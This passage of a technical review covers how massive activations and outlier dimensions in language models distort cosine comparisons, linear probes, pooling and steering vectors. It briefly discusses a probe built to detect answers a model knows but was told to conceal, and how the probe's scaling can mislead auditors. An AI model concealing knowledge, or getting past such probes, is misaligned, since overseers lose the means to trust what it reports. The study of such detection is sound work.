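In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested when this remaining variation matters in practice. The study used 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, 19 similarity measures and seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. For each model, Parupudi calculated the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. This share was above 1% for nine models and below 1% for the other ten.

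In the ten models with evenly spread variance, the best alternative to cosine similarity improved rank correlation with the labels by an average of 0.001. In the other nine, it improved rank correlation by 0.055, a relative gain of about 20%. Across all 19 models, the size of the gain had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the top coordinate's share of the variance.

The best alternative compared the order of the coordinates instead of their values. A value of 60 then counts only as the highest rank, one step above the next coordinate, however large the gap. The advantage remained after Parupudi rescaled all vectors to the same length, so differences in length can't explain it.

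Parupudi then removed the directions with the most variance. In the nine affected models, cosine similarity recovered most of what it had lost, and the alternatives lost nearly all their advantage over it. Removing the directions changed little in the other ten models. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes any other information they contain.

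Training for cosine similarity usually produces evenly spread vectors, but E5-Mistral is in the affected group despite this training. Multilingual BERT is unaffected even though it was not trained this way. Measuring the variance share is therefore safer than inferring it from how a model was trained.

### How normalization spreads an error

Outliers can also distort predictions of a model's activations, because normalization divides every coordinate by the same number. Suppose a vector has one coordinate of 60 and 4,095 coordinates of 0.3, and a researcher predicts the small ones exactly but the large one 10% too low. The predicted vector's root mean square is then about 9% too low, so dividing by it makes the small coordinates about 10% too high.

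| | Large coordinate | Every other coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| True vector | 60 | 0.3 |
| Predicted vector | 54 | 0.3 |
| True vector after RMSNorm | 61.0 | 0.305 |
| Predicted vector after RMSNorm | 60.3 | 0.335 |

After normalization, the large coordinate is wrong by only about 1%, but all the others are wrong by 10%. The prediction had been exactly right for these coordinates. They change because the large coordinate supplies 91% of the squared length and so largely determines the number that RMSNorm divides by. For a small error $\delta$ in coordinate $k$, the root mean square changes by a fraction of about

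$$\frac{x_k^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{x_k}.$$

A 10% error in one of the small coordinates would change the root mean square by only about 0.0002%.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) includes a lemma that bounds the error after LayerNorm. If two vectors differ by at most $\epsilon$, their LayerNorm outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ divided by the smaller of their standard deviations, leaving the gains aside. An error of a given size can therefore do less harm to a spike token, whose standard deviation is very large. But the lemma bounds only the combined error, not how it is spread across coordinates, and errors in massive activations can also be large in absolute terms.

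### The pinning test

Adler and colleagues tested how much these errors matter in practice by trying to predict the average vector of each common token at every layer. They started from the token vectors at the model's input and applied the model's own feed-forward blocks and an average of each attention head's behavior over a large body of text. Each layer's prediction was the input for the next, so errors could build up.

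They then "pinned" the outlier dimensions, holding them at their average values from real text throughout the prediction. A dimension counted as an outlier if its root mean square over the token averages was more than 15 times the median in any layer. The table shows the cosine similarity between predicted and true vectors in the last layer, after subtracting the mean.

| Model | Pinned coordinates | Without pinning | With pinning |
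|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 of 768 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 of 2,304 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53 of 5,120 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 4,096 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 of 3,072 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In three of the five models, pinning about 1% of the coordinates or fewer to their correct values clearly improved the prediction. Pinning made no difference when Adler and colleagues gave each layer the true vectors as input, which suggests that most of the gain comes from stopping errors that spread from layer to layer. Part of it could still come from the pinned coordinates themselves being correct.

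Pinning helped most when a prediction was badly wrong. For Qwen3-14B, Adler and colleagues also tried cruder versions of the averaged attention. One had an average error more than 24 times the size of the true centred vectors, and pinning reduced this to 0.89 times. But with the standard method, pinning raised the average similarity over all layers only from 0.816 to 0.826, while the relative error rose from 0.64 to 0.72.

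The Llama models didn't benefit because their errors have another source. In Llama-3.2-3B, the second layer's feed-forward block amplified the incoming error about 17-fold, and about 25 of its 8,192 neurons caused nearly all of this growth. The coordinate with the largest massive activation contributed only 1.2% of the amplified error.

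## Linear probes: scaling, pooling and comparing directions

Li and Subramani showed that a linear probe can find information even when one direction holds nearly all the variance. But outliers still affect which direction the probe learns and how similar two probes appear. The size of the effect depends on how researchers scale the coordinates and which tokens they include.

### How scale enters the training

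Logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, usually includes a penalty on large weights. For activation vectors $x_n$ with labels $y_n = \pm 1$, training minimizes

$$\sum_n \log\left(1+e^{-y_n(w\cdot x_n+b)}\right)+\frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. The penalty treats all weights alike, although the coordinates they multiply can differ in size by a factor of hundreds. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 60 across the examples and another has 0.3. For a one-standard-deviation change to move the score by 1, the first coordinate needs a weight of 0.017 and the second needs 3.3. The second weight costs 40,000 times as much in the penalty, so the probe can use the first coordinate almost for free. A weak or accidental link between an outlier dimension and the label can then win over a stronger signal in the small coordinates.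 Sometimes the outlier dimension really does separate the classes, as in Rudman and colleagues' fine-tuned models, and cheap access to it helps.

Without rescaling, high-variance dimensions dominate the fit because they add so little to the penalty. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives uneven variances as the reason for rescaling all 2,560 coordinates before fitting, but incorrectly says that high-variance dimensions would otherwise dominate the penalty.

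Uneven scales also slow down gradient descent. The curvature of the loss along a weight is proportional to the average square of its coordinate's values. A learning rate low enough for the first weight in the example is about 40,000 times too low for the second. If training stops early, the probe relies mostly on the outlier dimension. Even a coordinate that stays near 60 for every input causes this problem, unless researchers subtract its mean. Li and Subramani avoided the problem by using ridge regression, which has a similar penalty but computes the weights directly from a formula.

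Rescaling each coordinate doesn't change whether a linear probe can separate the classes, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes. But with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, many directions separate the classes for almost any labelling of the training data. The scale of the coordinates influences which direction training finds, even with a very weak regularization penalty. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that under such a weak penalty the probe tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, and the width of a gap depends on the units of each coordinate.

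Scale can greatly reduce the accuracy of mean-difference probes, even though they have no penalty or optimizer. Dingeto's *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) used such a probe to identify which answer a model recognized as correct after a prompt had told it to answer wrongly. The probe direction was the average difference between the vectors of correct and incorrect options, and the highest-scoring option was taken as the recognized answer. On Google's Gemma-3, accuracy was 0.389 with raw activations and 0.735 after standardization, where guessing would give 0.25. In a related analysis, the raw probe scored only 0.340 when the model was answering honestly, so concealment didn't explain the low score. An auditor who saw only the raw result could have concluded that Gemma-3 didn't know the answers.

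### Standardizing and converting back

For a probe, the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ used to standardize coordinate $i$ come from the training examples:

$$\tilde x_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

A probe trained on these values has weights $\tilde w_i$ and an offset $\tilde b$. Substituting the definition of $\tilde x_i$ into its score gives an equivalent probe for raw activations:

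$$w_i=\frac{\tilde w_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad b=\tilde b-\sum_i\frac{\tilde w_i\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

*HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answer will be true, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) both convert their probes this way. If both coordinates in the earlier example have a standardized weight of 1, their raw weights are 0.017 and 3.3, so a small raw weight on an outlier dimension doesn't mean the probe doesn't use it.

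The same formula explains Dingeto's improvement. Standardizing turns a mean difference of $\Delta_i$ into $\Delta_i/\sigma_i$, and converting this weight back to the original coordinates divides by $\sigma_i$ again. The probe therefore uses $\Delta_i/\sigma_i^2$ where the raw version uses $\Delta_i$, so the weight on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 60 is divided by 3,600.

Displacements convert in the opposite way to weights. A step of one standardized unit along coordinate $i$ is a step of $\sigma_i$ in the residual stream. This rule applies when adding a vector to the model's activations.

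Standardization works poorly if a few spike tokens remain in the data. Suppose one vector in a thousand has a value of 2,557 in some coordinate and the others vary by 0.3. The coordinate's standard deviation is then about 81. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation to 0.004, while the spike token's value is still about 32. The probe can then barely use that coordinate at ordinary tokens, so it is better to remove spike tokens before calculating the means and standard deviations.

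### Unit length and whitening

Researchers also rescale activations by dividing each vector by its own length, or by whitening, which uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations to give every direction the same variance.

| Method | Formula | Effect on an outlier dimension | What the probe can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization | $(x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ | Same variance as the other coordinates | Which coordinates were large |
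| Unit length | $x/\lVert x\rVert$ | Still as large relative to the others | The length of each vector |
| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$ | Same variance, and no correlation with other coordinates | Which directions varied most and which coordinates varied together |

Dividing by length doesn't solve the scale problem, because a coordinate 200 times larger than its neighbours is still 200 times larger afterwards. Undoing the division also requires a record of the lengths, while the other two methods can be undone from the stored statistics as long as no variance is zero.

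Standardization only works on outliers that line up with single coordinates. If a dominant direction is spread over all coordinates, as it would be after a rotation, each coordinate has about the same variance, so the direction stays dominant after standardization. Whitening removes the dominance in both cases.

The cost of whitening is that it amplifies directions that hardly vary, many of which contain mostly noise. It also requires an estimate of about 8.4 million variances and covariances for a vector with 4,096 coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, the covariance matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance:

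$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance and $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain mean difference, and a smaller $\lambda$ corrects more strongly for the covariance.

The right $\lambda$ depends on the model. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would apply almost none of the correction in Llama and nearly all of it in Gemma, so Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ as a multiple of the average variance. Outliers can inflate this average. If one coordinate has a variance of 3,600 and the other 4,095 each have a variance of 0.09, the average is 0.97, about 11 times the variance of a typical coordinate.

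Another solution is to whiten only the principal components with the most variance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this with the top 200 components to measure a probe's accuracy, but traces the plain mean difference through the model, so the accuracy is for a different direction from the one it analyzes. Keeping only the top components can also remove the information a probe needs. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that true and false statements were mixed along the directions of highest variance in Llama-3.3-70B, although probes separated them almost perfectly.

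### What an average over tokens contains

A common way to get a single answer for a whole text is mean pooling. In the version described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the score for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j = w\cdot\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j\right).$$

Mean pooling gives each of a text's $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$, so a massive activation at the first token contributes less to the average as the text gets longer. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,557 contributes about 20 to the average over 128 tokens and about 40 over 64. Other tokens have small values in this coordinate, so a mean-pooled probe could use it to estimate the text's length. Because the massive activation hardly varies from text to text, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly 6%. The first period or newline can add another 802, or about 6 after averaging over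 128 tokens, so the pooled value also depends on whether the text contains one.

This calculation uses values measured in one model and doesn't show that any published probe relies on length. The problem arises only when length is related to the label, for example if a model's refusals are shorter than its other answers. A classifier that uses only length is a simple way to check for this. Tsatsos ran one on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that use similar alarming words. Its AUC (the probability that a random unsafe request scores higher than a random safe one) was 0.508, so length was almost useless for telling them apart on that dataset.

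Other pooling methods have different weaknesses. Taking the highest token score gives nearly the same result for every text if the spike token always scores highest. In attention pooling, the probe learns a query vector and weights the tokens with a softmax over their query scores. If the query has a weight of 0.01 on the coordinate where the spike token's value is 2,557, that coordinate adds 25.6 to the token's score, and the token gets practically all the attention. If the weight is −0.01, the token gets practically none.

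The simplest fix is to leave spike tokens out of the pool. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines all its pooling methods over a chosen set of tokens, so spike tokens are easy to exclude. Excluding special tokens isn't enough when a model receives no BOS token, because the massive activations then occur at the first ordinary word.

Running a model without its usual BOS token is riskier. Owen and colleagues found that this removed the massive activations from Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but only shrank them in three Gemma 3 models. Perplexity got worse in every Gemma model they tested, so a probe trained this way uses activations from a model that isn't working normally.

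### Why the last token is usually safer

A probe that reads only the last token avoids most of these problems, because spike tokens are usually at the start of a text and the probe uses the last token's vector at full weight however long the text is.

*Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that attention sinks also occur at later tokens, especially in middle layers. A sink doesn't always carry massive activations, but in LLaMA2-7B the first period in a text often does. In a dataset of single sentences that end in periods, the last token could therefore carry massive activations in every example.

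The last token isn't always the most accurate either. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with mean pooling in three models, leaving out special tokens. Mean pooling lowered the AUC by 0.007 to 0.016 for detecting true answers and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for detecting positive reviews, but none of the gains were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averaging over the tokens a model generates gives better text vectors than using any single token. Generated tokens come after the prompt, so this average leaves out the first token. The evidence supports averaging over tokens that carry relevant content, but not over all tokens.

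### Can a probe rely on vector length alone?

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether the length of an activation vector predicts its label. They trained probes on raw vectors, on vectors rescaled to length one, and on the length alone. The labels were for truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments), and sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB). The accuracies below are averages over the four datasets. The variation columns give the standard deviation of the lengths as a percentage of their mean, at a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

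| Model | Variation, last prompt token | Variation, all prompt tokens | Raw accuracy | Unit-length accuracy | Length-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 126.1% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
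| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |

For these concepts, the information is in the direction of the vector. Rescaling vectors to length one changed accuracy by no more than 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations. Probes that used only the length scored between 45.2% and 57.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

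The Llama and Qwen models are a fairly easy test because their vector lengths at the last prompt token vary by less than 10%, so rescaling changes little. Gemma is a harder test, and the result was the same. However, Gemma's raw accuracy was lower than that of the other models, and rescaling whole vectors wouldn't help if uneven coordinates were the cause.

The variation over all prompt tokens is much larger because it includes the start of the prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that the start's influence fades as they include more tokens, which is the same pattern that causes the pooling problem. In the earlier worked example, one spike token among 128 would produce a variation of about 615%, so a single token per prompt could plausibly explain the 479% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the accuracy results don't settle whether mean-pooled probes rely on text length. Training a length-only probe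 on the pooled vectors would test this more directly.

### A probe's weights and the concept's direction

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose the first coordinate contains the label plus some large variation, $x_1 = y + n$, and the second contains only that variation, $x_2 = n$. The best probe computes $x_1 - x_2 = y$, which gives the second coordinate a weight of −1 even though that coordinate alone contains no information about the label. An outlier dimension can act like $x_2$, so a large probe weight on it doesn't show that it represents the concept.

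To recover the direction in which the activations change, researchers can multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, if $y$ is 1 or −1 equally often and $n$ has variance $v$ and is unrelated to $y$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+v & v\\ v & v\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result points along the first coordinate, like the difference between the class means. Sadeghi and Becker derive the same relation for the whitened probe $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. In their experiments, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

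### Comparing directions between models

Researchers often use cosine similarity to check whether two probes or two models represent a concept in the same way. Tsatsos shows how outliers can distort this comparison. For each of four base models, Tsatsos calculated a "safety direction", the mean activation over unsafe requests minus the mean over safe ones. Tsatsos then compared it with the corresponding direction in a distilled version of the model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text from its larger R1 model.

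Tsatsos repeated the comparison eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The scaled cosines below were computed after dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. The last column shows how much the AUC changed when Tsatsos applied the base model's logistic probe to the distilled model without retraining.

| Base model | Scaled cosine | Raw cosine | Range of raw cosines | Change in AUC |
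|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.875 | 0.63 to 0.99 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.911 | 0.84 to 0.99 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.75 to 1.00 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.976 | 0.92 to 1.00 | +0.010 |

The raw cosines are higher and much less stable than the scaled ones. For the 32B model, the raw average corresponds to a turn of about 13 degrees in the direction, and the scaled average to about 31. Tsatsos attributes the difference to a few very large coordinates and doesn't interpret the raw figures.

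Short prompts may add to the instability. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and used no BOS token. A prompt such as "How can I kill a Python process?" has about eight tokens, so the average includes its first word and any massive activations there. If a few such prompts were split unevenly between the safe and unsafe classes, they could dominate the raw mean difference.

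Even the scaled cosine is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. The safety directions turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by no more than about 0.01. A probe's score changes only with movement along its weight vector, so a direction can turn in many ways without affecting the score.

### Comparing probes by their scores

The weights of trained probes can mislead in the opposite way. For example, two probes might have weights (0.05, 1) and (0.05, −1) on coordinates with standard deviations of 60 and 0.3. The cosine between the weight vectors is −0.995, so the probes look like opposites. But the first coordinate contributes a standard deviation of 3 to each probe's score, and the second contributes only 0.3. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the scores have a correlation of 0.98.

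Ying and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account, the Mahalanobis cosine:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the test data, this is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data.

They trained probes on different kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on the other kinds. The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes predicted how well a probe transferred with $R^2 = 0.98$, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, yet a probe trained on definitions reached an AUC of 0.99 on facts about the world. In simulations with five kinds of synthetic data, $R^2$ was 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

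Ying and colleagues attribute the failure of the ordinary cosine to thousands of directions with little variance, not to massive activations. A probe's weights in those directions can be mostly noise because they hardly affect its scores. Tsatsos's raw cosines fail instead because mean differences tend to be largest in the coordinates that vary most.

The near-perfect fit is also less surprising than it looks, because a probe whose scores correlate highly with those of an accurate probe will usually classify the dataset well too. Calculating the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on the test dataset, and anyone with the labels to train one could measure transfer directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining why probes transfer than for predicting whether they will.

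It also depends on which tokens go into $\Sigma$. If a spike token's direction accounts for 99.5% of the variance, the scores of almost any two probes have a correlation close to 1 or −1, whatever the probes detect. The covariance should come from the kind of tokens the probes are used on, excluding spike tokens.

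## Steering vectors: strength, token position and norm

Unlike a probe, a steering vector changes the activation, and how far it turns it depends on the activation's norm (length). The same steering vector can turn an ordinary token's activation by tens of degrees but barely turn a spike token's, which is much longer.

### The difference-in-means recipe

To steer a model towards positive sentiment, for example, researchers collect $N$ pairs of texts with the same prompt and opposite sentiment. They record an activation $a_i^+$ or $a_i^-$ for each text at one layer and average the differences:

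$$v = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right).$$

Researchers then add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream vector $h$ at that layer. They also have to choose which tokens to record activations from. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) compares three choices for free-text answers: the mean over the answer's tokens, the answer's last token, and the last prompt token before the answer. All three leave out the start of the prompt, where massive activations usually occur. The choice also matters because, according to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the most effective activations reflect what the model is about to do more than whether the target appears in the text.

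Finding a good layer and strength can take many trials. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 runs for each behaviour. To shorten the search, they projected the training activations onto $v$ and measured how well the two classes separate:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_+^2+s_-^2)}}.$$

Here $m_\pm$ and $s_\pm$ are the mean and standard deviation of each class along $v$. Steering only at the three layers with the highest $d'$ recovered a median of 97% of the best improvement on multiple-choice questions, and 90% to 100% with free-text answers. Multiplying all activations by a constant leaves $d'$ unchanged, so researchers can use it to compare layers with different norms, but not to decide how large $\alpha$ should be.

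### Why strength is relative

The next block receives the steered vector only after RMSNorm has rescaled it to a fixed length, leaving the learned gains aside. Steering can therefore affect this block only by changing the vector's direction. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, the vector turns by an angle $\phi$ with

$$\tan\phi = \frac{\alpha\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The table applies this to the ordinary token and the spike token from the earlier worked example.

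| | Ordinary token | Spike token |
|---|---|---|
| Norm before steering | 19.2 | 2,968 |
| Length of the added vector | 10 | 10 |
| Change in direction | 27.5° | 0.2° |
| Length of the steering component after RMSNorm, out of 64 | 29.6 | 0.2 |

Turning the spike token by 27.5 degrees would take a vector of length 1,546. The learned gains may narrow this gap somewhat, because they tend to shrink the largest coordinates.

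A spike token resists steering this strongly only after its massive activation has formed. Before the step-up block, its vector has an ordinary length, so steering in the first layers could turn it away from the direction that triggers the massive activation. In the quadratic approximation, turning a perfectly aligned input by 27.5 degrees would reduce the massive activation by about 21%.

Very strong steering makes an ordinary token resemble a spike token. Adding a vector of length 1,000 to an ordinary token leaves only about 2% of the normalized vector's length along the token's original direction. The next block therefore receives nearly the same input for every token steered this way, and later blocks can barely change the direction of these tokens' vectors. The rest of the text can still be fluent if other tokens attend to the steered ones only weakly.

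### Norms grow with depth

In 2023, researchers found that the norms of ordinary tokens' vectors in GPT-2 XL grew by about 4.5% per layer, or almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41. They excluded the first position, where the norm grew much faster at the start and then levelled off. They favoured the explanation that normalization makes it easier for a model to drown out old information with larger new vectors than to cancel it. In some of the other models they examined, norms fell.

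If a token's norm grows fivefold between an early layer and a later one, a vector of length 10 that would turn the token by 27.5 degrees at the early layer would turn it by only about 6 degrees at the later one. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense and aspect and found that the best strength tended to rise with depth. The best strength differed between models, ranging from 5 to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 100 to 250 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose activations generally have higher norms. The original tense was also more strongly present at later layers, roughly in proportion to the norm, so overriding it required a longer vector.

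Researchers who use norms to choose a strength should measure them at the tokens they plan to steer. In a text with 127 ordinary tokens and one spike token, with the norms from the example, the average norm is 42, more than twice that of an ordinary token. A vector scaled to 52% of this average would turn ordinary tokens by 49 degrees, instead of the 27.5 degrees produced by scaling it to 52% of their own norm.

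### Raw, unit-length and norm-matched vectors

Papers report steering strengths under several conventions, so the numbers are often not comparable. The training data determine the length of a raw vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately leaves its vectors unnormalized, so the same $\alpha$ can produce a larger step for one concept than for another. When it compares extraction methods, however, it rescales all the vectors to a common norm so that only their directions differ.

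Klerings and colleagues instead scaled each direction to length one, so $\alpha$ is the length of the step. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies a unit vector by a fixed fraction of each steered token's norm. If the vector is perpendicular to the tokens' activations, it turns them all by the same angle. The method steers tokens during generation, but applying the rule to a whole prompt would turn spike tokens by that angle too.

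| Convention | Added vector | What a fixed setting keeps constant |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | $\alpha v$ | A multiple of the difference in the training data |
| Unit length | $\alpha v/\lVert v\rVert$ | The length of the step |
| Matched to a reference norm | $\alpha c\,v/\lVert v\rVert$, with the same $c$ for all vectors | The length of the step relative to the reference |
| Relative to the token | $\alpha\lVert h\rVert\,v/\lVert v\rVert$ | The angle, if $v$ is perpendicular to $h$ |

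In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that these conventions are hidden assumptions about scale. Doubling all activations leaves angles unchanged, but the length of an intervention has meaning only once the scale is fixed. They point out that contrastive activation addition, a common form of the difference-in-means method, equalizes vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers. The earlier method Activation Addition doesn't equalize them across either, so a coefficient of 5 means different things in the two methods.

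Doubling the embeddings and the outputs of all blocks in a pre-norm model doubles the residual stream everywhere, but RMSNorm removes the factor of two, so the model makes essentially the same predictions. A steering vector of fixed size then has only about half its former effect, while one scaled to the token's residual-stream norm works as before.

Yao and colleagues also give an example of a consistent convention. A method for eliciting truthful answers multiplies a unit direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so doubling the activations doubles the step. As with standardized probes, though, a few spike tokens in the sample could inflate the standard deviation.

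### How outliers can enter the vector

The steering vector can also contain outliers, most easily when researchers average over whole prompts. As with mean-pooled probes, a massive activation then contributes less to the average in a longer text. If the positive prompts have 20 tokens and the negative ones 25, this difference in length alone makes the two averages in LLaMA2-7B differ by about 26 in the largest coordinate, which is more than the entire norm of the ordinary token in the example.

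Adding such a vector would push ordinary tokens towards the direction of a spike token. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that, in a speech recognition model built on Llama, rotating an ordinary token's vector towards that of the BOS token produced both an attention sink and massive activations at that position. Rotating sink tokens towards nearby ordinary ones removed both. A contaminated steering vector might have the same effect, but the paper did not test steering, and such a vector may not turn a token far enough.

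Outlier dimensions can cause a similar problem even without spike tokens. Suppose researchers compare 100 unrelated examples from each class, and one coordinate has a standard deviation of 60 but nothing to do with the concept. Chance will typically make the class means differ by about 8.5 in that coordinate. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.3, their chance differences together have a length of only about 2.7. Comparing pairs of examples that share a prompt reduces the problem, because much of the variation cancels within each pair.

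No one appears to have measured how much either route contributes to a real steering vector. For outlier dimensions, Tsatsos's unstable cosines between mean-difference directions are indirect evidence. In the nearest measurement from a steering study, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a few large-magnitude samples can dominate the average in Gemma 3 27B. Scaling every difference to length one before averaging helped for 12 of 20 concepts, which is not clearly better than chance.

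Robertson and colleagues did not trace these samples to spike tokens. They averaged over the model's responses, so the prompt's first token can't be the direct cause. Outlier dimensions could be the cause, since Gemma 3 27B had the largest activation in Chen and colleagues' survey, but a few unusual responses could have the same effect. Scaling each difference to length one doesn't help if the same coordinate is too large in all of them.

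### Separating angle from norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the norm of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva tested these two effects separately. For an activation $x$ with norm $r$ and a steering direction $s$ of length one, they write

$$x = r\left(c\,s+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,p\right),$$

where $p$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $s$. The number $c$, which they call the concept score, is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between $x$ and $s$. They compared six methods, to which the table gives descriptive names.

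| Method | Steered vector | Keeps the norm | Sets the same score at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | $x+\alpha s$ | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | $r\,(x+\alpha s)/\lVert x+\alpha s\rVert$ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | $x+\alpha_x s$ | No | Yes |
| Spherical | $r(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,p)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Additive spherical | $r(\cos\theta'\,s+\sin\theta'\,p)$, with $\theta'=\max(\theta-\Delta\theta,0)$ | Yes | No |
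| Norm-scaled spherical | $\beta r(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,p)$ | Only if $\beta=1$ | Yes |

In matched addition, each token gets its own strength, chosen so that its score becomes the target $\gamma$:

$$\alpha_x = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-c\right).$$

Matched addition and spherical steering produce activations with the same direction, so the results differ only in norm. For a token whose activation starts perpendicular to $s$, matched addition increases the norm by 5% at $\gamma=0.3$ and by 40% at $\gamma=0.7$.

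Some existing steering methods preserve each activation's norm. *Angular Steering* (2025) does this by rotating activations within a plane. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), which steers emotion in generated text, adds a vector and then restores each activation's original norm. It also keeps the activation's component along the steering direction between 0 and 40.

Aparin and Gaintseva reused the seven models from their probe experiments, along with the four datasets, which cover truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They built each direction from 256 pairs at the last prompt token and steered three quarters of the way through the model, at every position during generation. They measured task success, accuracy on 300 MMLU questions, and perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages. For the fixed-strength methods (plain, rescaled and additive spherical), they chose the strength that gave the desired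 average score.

The results of the norm-scaled method are averages over all models and datasets. A perplexity ratio of 2 means that steering doubled perplexity, and changes in task performance are in percentage points.

| Target score $\gamma$ | Perplexity ratio, $\beta=1$ | Perplexity ratio, $\beta=1.2$ | Task change, $\beta=1$ | Task change, $\beta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
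| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

The angle largely determines how strongly the concept appears. Changing the norm by up to 20% moved task scores by at most 2.5 points, which agrees with the finding that probes work equally well on unit-length activations. At high strength, perplexity depends much more on the norm. At $\gamma=0.7$, increasing the norm by 20% lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and this setting was the best of those tested in every fold.

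In practice, this benefit is small. Text with an 84-fold increase in perplexity is still badly damaged, and the task scores are lower than at $\gamma=0.5$. At $\gamma=0.3$, steering already achieves most of the task improvement, and the extra norm hardly matters.

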